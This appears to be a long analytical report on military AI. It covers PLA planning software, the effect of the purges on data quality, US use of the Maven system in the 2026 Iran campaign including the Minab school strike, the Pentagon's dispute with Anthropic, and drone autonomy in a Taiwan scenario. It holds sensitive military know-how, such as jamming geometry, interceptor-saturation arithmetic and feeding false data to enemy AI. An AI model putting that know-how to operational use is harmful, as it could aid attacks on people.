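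The PLA's War Skull system, whose second generation appeared in 2020, can switch between ready-made strategies to suit different opponents. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* adds that its value in real combat is uncertain. In 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reported that a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing at the PLA's National Defence University had given an artificial commander supreme authority over all branches of the armed forces in large computer wargames. The developers modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and confined it to a laboratory.

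Other products plan actual strikes. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the state arms company Norinco played a video of its Intelligent Precision Strike System, which had taken part in a PLA exercise. The system sent out drones, used their data to track targets, drew up strike plans and passed firing information to the weapons. According to the video, it did nearly all of this by itself, and people gave the order to fire. Taking part in an exercise puts it in at least the second grade, but the main account of its performance comes from the seller. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and divide up resources for mass air strikes. The American Maven system, which commanders have used in war, does similar work.

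Success in games is a poor guide to success in war because, as Black and Darken point out, games have fixed rules and known variables, while real operations have far more possible starting positions and moves. Chinese researchers describe similar problems with planning software. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that traditional methods of choosing between plans are easy to follow but rely too heavily on assumptions and expert judgement, and work best when the situation is stable. Methods that search through many possible plans are fast but have trouble with uncertainty.

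### An assistant for battalion commanders

That review came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Another team there has built an AI assistant for battalion commanders, who each lead several hundred soldiers. The South China Morning Post reported on it in 2026, and the Romanian news site Digi24 passed on the details.

The assistant combines a language model with live battlefield reports. Its main task is to identify the facts a commander most needs but lacks. The NUDT team tested it in a simulated beach assault in which armoured units were pushing inland. The assistant detected enemy movement but had no reports of where the enemy's reserves were. It flagged this gap as dangerous and recommended sending scouts, who could uncover an ambush.

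The team compared the assistant with five military experts who averaged twelve years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. Digi24 reports that the assistant made decisions 43% faster than the experts and, when jamming disrupted communications, recalled vital information with more than 90% accuracy. The speed figure is ambiguous, because if the experts took ten minutes over a decision, 43% faster could mean that the assistant took just under six minutes or about seven.

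A comparison with five experts is enough to suggest that the assistant is quick. If it had no real advantage and each contest were a coin toss, it would beat all five only about once in 32 tries. But Digi24 reports only the overall gain, and one unusually slow expert could considerably shift an average of five. A sample this small cannot establish how large the advantage would be among the PLA's hundreds of battalion commanders.

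The test is even weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions. A quick decision can still be a bad one, such as advancing into a minefield. Recall just above 90% would leave almost one vital fact in ten wrong or missing, and the minefield's location could be among them. Jamming mainly blocks messages, but an enemy could also send false ones, which would test whether the assistant can identify reliable reports. The developers say the assistant specializes in coastal fighting and that they have not tested it in cities or mountains, so it might be of little help once troops moved from the beach into one of Taiwan's towns.

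They also acknowledge a "cold start" problem. The assistant uses a commander's past decisions as a baseline, so it has no baseline for a new commander. Other Chinese researchers faced a similar problem with software that advises on aircraft accidents aboard a carrier. *LLM-enhanced emergency decision-making method for cold-start carrier aircraft support operations* describes how they used a language model to estimate which known responses might suit an unfamiliar accident. On simulated data, their recommendations had 72% higher precision than those of a method that looked up past cases. The NUDT team may be able to reduce its own problem in a similar way, though a new officer's habits are harder to infer than the features of an accident.

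According to the Post's opening lines, as they appear in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, the Chinese military has "reportedly deployed" the assistant. The experiment shows only that the assistant was demonstrated. If ordinary battalions already use it, it belongs a grade higher, but Digi24's account does not name any such unit.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

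Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a much larger gain in speed in May 2025. They said their system, built on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain and forces, in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim in a review of Chinese military AI, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), but could not verify it.

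The comparison with human planners is doubtful. To get through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, a team working without sleep would have to finish one about every 17 seconds, which is too little time for any staff to study a new arrangement of terrain and forces. Either the comparison assumed a very large number of planners, or it assumed planners with software, or the researchers estimated the figure.

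The system processed about 208 scenarios a second. At that rate, a language model could write very little about each one unless it ran on many chips at once. The DeepSeek model may instead have set up the problem and summarised the results, while a simpler simulator did the calculations. That would be a sensible design, but its speed would not be new, because simulators were already fast before language models existed.

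Ten thousand scenarios also cover only a small fraction of the ways a war over Taiwan could unfold. Four variables with ten possible values each give 10,000 combinations, and such a war has far more than four variables. The scenarios may also share the same mistakes. If all of them place a Patriot battery at a site it left last week, that error will affect all 10,000 results the software produces in 48 seconds. Running many scenarios can still help planners learn which assumptions matter most, provided they vary the right ones.

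### Supplying an army across the strait

Whatever plan the PLA chose, it would have to move fuel, ammunition and food across the water while under attack. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *China’s Military AI Logistics* that the PLA is using AI to forecast demand, choose routes and predict equipment breakdowns. Networked sensors monitor its fuel stocks, and it has tested cargo drones and automated scheduling during exercises in coastal and mountain regions.

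Much of this relies on civilian ports, freight companies and communications. Relying on them saves money in peacetime and gives the army access to a huge transport industry, but in a war an enemy could bomb the ports, cut the data links or hack a freight company's computers. A forecasting program trained on peacetime deliveries might also predict badly once ships began to sink. American planners, by contrast, accept higher peacetime costs so that their forward forces can rely on dispersed stocks and military networks.

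### Human command and the purges

Officers supply much of what a commander knows about his own forces, such as whether the crews are well trained, though sensors can report some facts, such as fuel levels, directly to a computer. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that Xi's purges give those officers a reason to lie, and that their lies will spoil the data on which planning software depends.

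On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the department that plans operations. Their removal left only Xi and one general on the Central Military Commission, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. That general, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

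The purges make AI more attractive to leaders who distrust their officers. The PLA's purchasing notices include requests for decision-support software, and the three CSET researchers who studied the notices argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may turn to such software to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens had also considered the software as a way around possible disloyalty.

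The army's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, rejects the idea that machines could replace the commander. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles it published between January 2018 and June 2026, and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. The number of articles insisting that a human commander keeps the final decision or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, so AI may sort information and propose options but must leave the decision to the commander.

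The insistence on human control grew only slightly faster than coverage of AI itself. Over the same period, articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, which can show how often the newspaper uses an argument but not what each article means by it. The newspaper is also published on behalf of the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution has authorised, not what officers privately believe.

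Lim found that the paper discussed bad data just as readily. In 2025 it ran 77 articles linking AI with data quality or management, up from nine in 2018. It used the term "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued rules warning officers against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article saying that the purges encourage false reports, or that such reports could end up in the army's AI. He acknowledges that censorship is enough to explain the silence, but argues that it still does harm because officers cannot debate a remedy for a problem they cannot name in print.

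One false number could change a plan. In an invented example, a fighter brigade has 40 aircraft, but only 24 can fly because the rest need engine parts. Its commander has watched two superiors disappear, so he reports that 36 are ready. The planning software has two options. The fast plan attacks a radar, a missile battery and two air bases on the same night, with eight aircraft for each target, or 32 in all. The slow plan sends 16 aircraft against the radar and the battery, keeps the others in reserve, and attacks the bases the next night. The programmers have set the software to choose the fast plan whenever enough aircraft are ready, because that plan gives the enemy no time to move its fighters.

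The software recommends the fast plan because 36 aircraft were reported, but it would have recommended the slow one if it had been given the true figure of 24. If the brigade goes ahead with the fast plan, it can send only six aircraft to each target, two fewer than needed. The slow plan would have sent the full eight to each of the first two targets and left eight in reserve. The software's calculations are correct, and the general who approves the plan has no reason to doubt it.

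Someone would probably notice twelve missing aircraft before take-off, but false training scores could go unnoticed for much longer. If a brigade reports that its crews hit four out of five targets in training when they really hit two, the planners may not find out until the first night of the war.

Lim applies his argument only to software that depends on reports from people. A brigade that exaggerates its readiness does not affect a program trained on sonar recordings. BladeAI would rank Taiwanese targets mostly using data from satellites and other sensors, but it would choose Chinese aircraft and missiles based on what Chinese units say they have. Sensors can replace some of these reports, as they do for fuel, and inspectors can check others.

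He has good evidence of an incentive to lie but no documented case in which a false report misled a PLA planning program. His statement that every inflated report "becomes training data" goes too far, because developers can leave out doubtful records. The China Leadership Monitor also interprets the purges differently, concluding from officers' biographies that most aim to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA so that it will be ready for combat. If so, the purges might eventually lead officers to report more honestly. For now, though, they have probably set the army back, according to the journal, because key posts are vacant or have gone to less experienced officers.

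Bad data could cause software to mispredict the outcome of a war over Taiwan, which could make Xi too confident and contribute to a decision to start one. A year before Zhang's fall, FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warned that filtered reports combined with heavy reliance on AI could give Beijing a false sense of readiness, and compared this with Russia's misjudgements in Ukraine.

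Some in Taiwan want to exploit the weakness. Chang Chih-wei, writing in a journal of Taiwan's navy, fears that PLA software such as War Skull will find Taiwan's hidden forces, and recommends feeding it false data and using decoys. These tactics could protect ships and missile launchers once fighting had begun, but they would be riskier before a war. False data that made Taiwan look weaker could lead the software to predict an easy victory, although decoys that made it look stronger might help to deter an attack.

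## What American use of AI against Iran shows

American use of AI against Iran is the closest thing to a combat test of planning software like China's. The United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI to help choose and strike thousands of targets. Israel has also used AI for targeting, notably in Gaza, but most published figures for the Iran campaign are American and concern one program, the Maven Smart System. Maven has been used in combat, which is the top grade of evidence, and no comparable Chinese system is known to have been.

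### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, soon replaced it. Maven's software now puts drone video, satellite images, radar and signals intelligence on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

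Suppose a drone films a missile launcher. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst checks the label. An operator selects the target, and Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, orders the strike and later looks at images of the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

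In late 2024 Maven began to include Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, though the Pentagon says it has since stopped using Claude. Staff could question Claude in ordinary English or ask it for possible courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, wrote that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them, and produce a new list from damage reports within minutes. The Department of War expects the PLA to struggle to update its target lists from damage reports that quickly in a bombardment of Taiwan.

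Maven therefore speeds up nearly every step of the kill chain except the weapon's flight. People still check the labels, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order, so it remains a decision-support system. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions, while AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

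### Targets, tempo and staff

Most of the figures on the campaign come from the US government. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reported several of these official figures. Al-Monitor (2026) reported an outside estimate of the campaign's later pace.

| Figure | Who gave it | What remains open |
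|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Central Command, in Bloomberg Government | How many were on lists prepared before the war |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 1,500 air-defence targets | The White House, in Klare | How many the strikes put out of action |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | CSIS, in Al-Monitor | How many Maven helped to find |
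| About 20 billion tokens on one day | A Pentagon spokesperson, in Breaking Defense | What the staff used them for |
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | An assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in CSIS | Whether so few people would be enough in a war |
| Targeting five times faster with language models | An anonymous intelligence official, in CSIS | How anyone measured it |

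Cooper called the opening day's effort nearly "double the scale" of the American assault on Iraq in 2003, while CSIS describes the day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003, without Maven, the software cannot have increased the number of strikes tenfold. It may have sped up staff work tenfold, but the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

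The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's number. An attacker can spend years preparing the first day's list, so the later pace is a better guide to how fast a force can keep finding and striking targets.

The Pentagon says peak daily use rose by 4,425%, which implies an earlier level of roughly 440 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Staff were clearly using the models a great deal, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what staff produced with them. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Sankar has a commercial interest in that claim, and both Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how well the company's product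 had performed. Nobody has published an estimate of what the same force would have achieved without Maven.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

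Officials familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation blamed the Minab school strike on old intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault that left little time to finalise the targets, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Some Central Command personnel had also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or contradictory information. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that they had used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm had reviewed the site.

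Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Maven does not appear to have malfunctioned, but its users trusted it to make a check it did not make. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for such inconsistencies, and one person familiar with it said it had already found some.

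A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House said the body behind the report had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Human approval is a weak safeguard when there is little time for it. A cell of 20 people working twelve-hour shifts to clear 1,000 targets a day would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target. Central Command had far more people than that, but an army that uses AI to reduce its staff also loses people who might notice something like the football pitch.

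Language models can introduce errors of their own. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN's anonymous sources, American special operations staff used AI to help produce an intelligence report that wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when further checks exposed the mistake. A similar error during a crisis over Taiwan could lead to the first shots between Chinese and American forces.

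### What the PLA's newspaper concluded

In April 2026 the *People's Liberation Army Daily* called the campaign a turning point, the first time armed forces had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to damage assessment, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The newspaper wanted the PLA to adopt AI faster, especially to identify and track targets and to predict an enemy's intentions. It said the war had "validated" AI's strategic value, but the public record does not separate AI's contribution from that of American air power.

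China has also warned publicly against letting AI decide matters of life and death. The PLA could build a close copy of Maven and still claim to respect that warning, because Maven leaves the order to a person. The PLA's newspaper has long held that AI may propose options as long as a commander decides.

In practice they conflict. The newspaper admires a system mainly attractive for its speed, and that speed left American staff with very little time for checks. A rule requiring only that a person approve each strike would have allowed the attack on the school. For the warning to have much effect, the PLA would also have to give its officers time, independent information and permission to reject a recommendation, and it has published little about any of these. The purges have probably made PLA officers less willing to object.

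### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude's use in Maven led to an unusually public argument over who may limit American military AI. In a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon accepted terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. It later demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. The label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and it lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

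Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

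In a separate brief, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

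The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude. It missed its own August deadline, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using the model against Iran the week before the announcement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A supplier whose model is built deeply into military software therefore has some leverage, but only for a while, since the Pentagon has signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

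For now, a company can refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but if it insists on limits to how its AI is used, it may lose its contract. The remaining limits are the law and the government's own policies. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Suppliers have even less power to restrict the PLA when it uses open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

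Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike on the school, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and the dispute over surveillance concerned Americans at home. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the long use of Claude in Maven, which is a battlefield management system.

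### From Iran to the Taiwan Strait

A Chinese bombardment of Taiwan would probably resemble the Iran campaign most on its first day. The PLA has watched the island for decades, and Taiwan's air bases and large radars cannot move. Because the strait is narrow, the PLA could attack with shorter-range weapons than American forces would need. AI would help schedule the attack, but planners could have drawn up much of the target list by hand years earlier.

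Mobile targets would be harder for China to find in Taiwan than they were for the United States in Iran. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence before 2026, which made it easier to fly surveillance aircraft over the country. Taiwan's Patriot and Sky Bow missiles could shoot down many Chinese drones in the first days of a war. Satellites would still give the PLA intermittent pictures, but a missile launcher could drive away between them.

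Jamming would be a problem for both sides. Maven depends on links between sensors, data centres and headquarters, and Stanley said his biggest fear was that computing capacity might not keep up with demand. Iran could do little to American satellites, whereas China has jammers and anti-satellite weapons. American and Taiwanese forces would also try to disrupt the PLA's links. An army that has cut its targeting staff because software does the work would struggle to choose targets if it lost the connection.

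Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, but it could not stop the bombing. The PLA could do much more damage. Its missiles can reach American bases on Okinawa and Guam, about 600 and 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. A targeting cell of 20 people would be valuable in such a war because it could fit into a few vehicles and keep moving, while a staff of 2,000 would need a headquarters the PLA could find. Taiwan could also hit ports and airfields on the Chinese coast, so Chinese planners would work under attack too.

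Defending Taiwan would require a different kind of targeting, because the most important targets would be a few hundred moving ships, many with their own air defences. Maven could help track them, but American forces might run out of long-range anti-ship missiles before they had hit them all. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran, but a president might forbid strikes on command posts in mainland China because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

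The failure in Minab would be easier to repeat in a war over Taiwan than the successes would. The United States had studied Iran for decades and one of its analysts had noticed the change, yet the school stayed on the list. The PLA could make the same mistake in Taiwan, where many military sites are close to homes and schools, and the United States could repeat it if it struck the Chinese mainland.

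Fast targeting also did not settle the war with Iran. American operations continued for months after the first 13,000 targets. If the PLA learned to choose targets as quickly, it would still have to make Taiwan surrender or land an army there.

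## Drones in a blockade or invasion

The PLA would have to watch Taiwan's ports for weeks to blockade the island, and get landing ships past its missiles to invade. Drones could do part of either job without putting crews at risk. Taiwan and the United States want drones to help sink the landing ships. Each side would jam the other's radio links, so a drone's value would depend heavily on what it could still do after losing contact with its pilot.

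### When the pilot loses contact

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. The defender has an advantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 100 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 10 kilometres from it, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can partly offset this advantage.

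The curve of the earth also limits radio control. A drone flying 100 metres above the sea loses direct contact with an antenna at sea level after about 40 kilometres, less than a third of the way across the strait. The PLA could relay the signal through a satellite or a high-flying aircraft, but Taiwan could try to jam the satellite link or shoot down the aircraft. Chinese strategists who study the war in Ukraine have recommended fibre-optic guidance, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so it has no radio link to jam. The cables are usually too short to cross the strait, but crews could launch the drones from ships near the beach.

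The other solution is to let the drone do more by itself. "Autonomous" can refer to several abilities. Under remote piloting, a person watches the video and steers, and a drone that loses its link will usually hover, turn back or crash. With automatic navigation, the drone flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so it can hit a runway but not a ship that has moved. Jamming can also block satellite navigation. Over land, a drone can compare what its camera records with a stored map, but one patch of sea looks much like another. Cheap motion sensors can estimate the drone's position instead, but their errors grow throughout the crossing, which would take about 50 minutes at 150 kilometres an hour.

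A drone with onboard target recognition uses software to pick out a ship or vehicle in its camera image and steer towards it, so it can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. If the software also chooses the target without human approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

In a true swarm, the drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves. If three of them detect the same ship, two can look for other ships, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its task. The hundreds of drones in a light show are not a true swarm, because each follows a preprogrammed path. Drones in a swarm need radio links to each other, but these are harder to jam than a link to a distant pilot because the drones are close together.

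### What Chinese companies and the PLA have shown

China's piloted drones are well proven. Both armies in Ukraine have flown large numbers of commercial Chinese-made Mavic quadcopters. *CHI UAS Revolution Advances* (2025), from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), reports that one version can find and track a target and pass its position to an armed drone. Automatic navigation is also routine.

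The public evidence for onboard target recognition is mostly advertising. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small Chinese company, offers a module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a small attack quadcopter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a civilian market for this as hard to imagine. The claim is technically plausible, since a compact model, perhaps distilled from a larger one, can run on a drone's own chip. It is unclear how well the module would distinguish a destroyer from a container ship in haze.

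The best-known swarming system is Atlas, which appeared in state-media footage in March 2026. The launch vehicle carried the logo of CETC, a state-owned electronics group. The vehicle holds 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control 96, according to EurAsian Times (2026). That exceeds the 80 or so aircraft in one PLA purchasing notice, though the footage doesn't show that Atlas can operate over the 320 kilometres the notice required. Nobody can fly 96 drones by hand, so software must do most of the flying. CETC also claims that the drones can finish their mission without any signal, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. No outsider has published a test of that claim under jamming.

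Larger aircraft could carry small drones most of the way. According to *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025), by CNA, an American research organisation that works closely with the US Navy, the Jiu Tian "mothership" has a 25-metre wingspan and can release 100 to 150 loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. It reportedly made a test flight in June 2025, according to the same paper. An aircraft that size would be an easy target for Taiwan's Patriot missiles unless it released its drones from a distance or the PLA had already destroyed the missile batteries. China also displayed an uncrewed aircraft the size of a fighter at its parade on 3 September 2025, but the display gave no evidence of how well it flies. The FH-95, a drone that can jam as well as scout, took part in swarm tests as recently as November 2025, according to T2COM.

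Chinese swarms have therefore reached the demonstration grade on the four-grade scale, and onboard recognition is somewhere between a claim and a demonstration. The PLA is interested in both. In March 2026 its newspaper published an article on "winning by quantity" with swarms, which McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* analyses for the US Army War College. But *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that institutional inertia may slow the PLA's learning from foreign wars and give Taiwan a chance to learn faster.

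### A blockade with drones alone

In June 2024, an engineering team from the PLA's unit 92116 published an early Chinese statement of the idea, a simulation in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. Drones had to blockade an unnamed island, long and narrow like Taiwan, with many air-defence launchers on land and hostile warships and submarines around it. According to Chen, in *PLA mulls drone-only island blockade while the US plans drone-only intervention*, the team argued that crewed forces were a costly way to find and attack scattered, well-hidden, mobile targets.

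A simulation cannot establish the article's opening claim that China can impose and maintain such a blockade. Just keeping drones in place would be a large task. Suppose the PLA wanted 50 over the shipping lanes at all times and each could stay for eight hours. It would need 150 flights a day, or 4,500 a month, and would also have to replace any drones that Taiwan shot down or that crashed in the strait's strong winter winds.

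A drone also cannot board a merchant ship and inspect its cargo. It can watch the ship, relay a warning or attack it. If the captain ignored the warning, an all-drone force would have to let the ship through or risk killing a civilian crew. The Chinese coast guard could board the ship instead, so drones would be more useful for guiding patrol ships than for replacing them.

Other Chinese researchers, from Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, have simulated using drones that carry jammers to block Starlink, the American satellite internet service. They estimated that blocking it across the whole of Taiwan would take 1,000 to 2,000 drones, according to OODA Loop's *China simulated a Starlink blockade over Taiwan that uses around 2,000 drones*. Taiwan covers about 36,000 square kilometres, so each drone would have to jam 18 to 36 square kilometres and stay in the air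 while Taiwan tried to shoot it down. No one has reported a trial on that scale.

CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a review of Chinese military writing from 2020 to 2024, found that the PLA was developing autonomous swarms largely because a war over Taiwan would be difficult. It also discussed using them in a landing to attack the defenders' radars and missile launchers before the ships came within range.

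### Two hundred drones against a hundred interceptors

A hypothetical example shows why autonomy matters so much in such an attack. Suppose 200 drones attack an air base defended by 100 interceptor missiles, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the defenders fire one missile at each of 100 drones, they shoot down about 80, and 120 get through. If they fire two at each drone, the chance of destroying it rises to 96%, but they can engage only 50 drones and shoot down about 48. Even if every interceptor destroyed a drone, 100 would get through.

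Suppose the defenders also use jammers, which stop 70% of piloted drones but only 10% of autonomous ones. The outcome depends on whether the defenders can tell which drones the jammers have stopped.

| Attack by 200 drones | Still able to attack after jamming | Get through if defenders can tell | Get through if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Piloted drones, with jamming | 60 | About 6 | 36 |
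| Autonomous drones, with jamming | 180 | 100 | 108 |

If the defenders can tell which piloted drones will miss because of jamming, they can save their 100 interceptors for the other 60, firing two at each of 40 drones and one at each of the remaining 20. If they cannot tell, they waste about 70 interceptors on drones that would have missed. In either case, the jammers make little difference against autonomous drones.

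The calculation assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which is probably its most serious fault. If the drones destroyed the radar that guides the interceptors, all the remaining shots could fail. Chinese researchers have also proposed drones that dodge interceptors, though Asia Times notes that nobody has tested the idea against faster interceptors. If dodging cut each interceptor's chance of success to 50%, 150 of the 200 drones would get through even without jamming.

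Other omitted factors would help the defenders, who might also have guns, decoys and cheap interceptor drones. Some of the attacking drones would break down or hit the wrong building, and 100 small warheads might do little damage to a concrete shelter. Actual results also depend on the ship or base under attack. CNA cites an estimate that if eight drones attacked a ship with the American Aegis air-defence system, an average of 2.8 would get through.

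The PLA could use cheap drones to exhaust Taiwan's supply of interceptors before firing its best missiles, even if every drone missed. In the war with Iran, drones that cost a few thousand dollars each forced the United States to fire interceptors costing millions, and it used about half of its Patriot stock, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Replacing those missiles will take four to five years.

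### Swarms in cities

If Chinese troops got off the beaches, much of the fighting would be in towns and cities. Buildings block radio signals and satellite navigation, so a drone there may need to operate on its own even if the enemy isn't jamming signals. *The Diplomat* has described PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for such fighting. According to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, which summarises the article, the PLA wants AI to take over battlefield decisions so that it can strike with minimal human oversight. That aim fits poorly with the PLA newspaper's insistence that a human commander keeps the final decision.

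In August 2025 the PLA tested "drone swarms and robot wolves" (four-legged robots) alongside soldiers in a simulated urban battle, according to CNA. The demonstration does not show whether the machines chose any targets. The Government of Canada's *The People’s Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare* describes a significant but narrowing gap between what the PLA says it intends to do and what it can do.

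Targets would be harder to recognise in a street than at sea. Navies operate a limited number of ship classes, each with a known outline, and ships cannot hide indoors. In a city, a soldier may look much like a civilian carrying a tool, and someone who was fighting a minute ago may now be surrendering. Software that reliably recognises landing ships could still be very dangerous to civilians in Taipei.

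### The "hellscape" and American drones

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told *The Washington Post* in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Drones in the air, on the surface and under water would hold up a Chinese fleet for about a month while the rest of the American force arrived. Chinese analysts replied that the PLA could counter the drones with larger swarms and more advanced AI (Wang, 2024). The PLA has since practised defending ships against attack drones, and state television showed a naval unit doing so in January 2026 (Wei, 2026, *PLA drills target swarms of suicide drones*).

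Judging by what it has made public, the Pentagon does not yet have the drones for this plan. Its Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but had delivered only hundreds by then. Of the 22,320 systems the Pentagon ordered under its drone initiative, it had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026, according to RUSI. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robots in 2025, so the American order equals roughly two days of Ukrainian production. This comparison overstates the gap, since most Ukrainian drones are small and could not cross the strait. Paparo also said his plan relied on classified systems, which may not appear in these totals.

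Distance makes the shortage worse. A study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that drones could help defeat an invasion but that China starts with more of them and is much closer to the fighting, according to The Maritime Executive's *The Right Unmanned Systems Could Help Defeat an Invasion of Taiwan*. Small drones stored in Texas would be useless in the first week, so the United States would have to store them in Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines beforehand, or build larger ones that can fly or sail much further.

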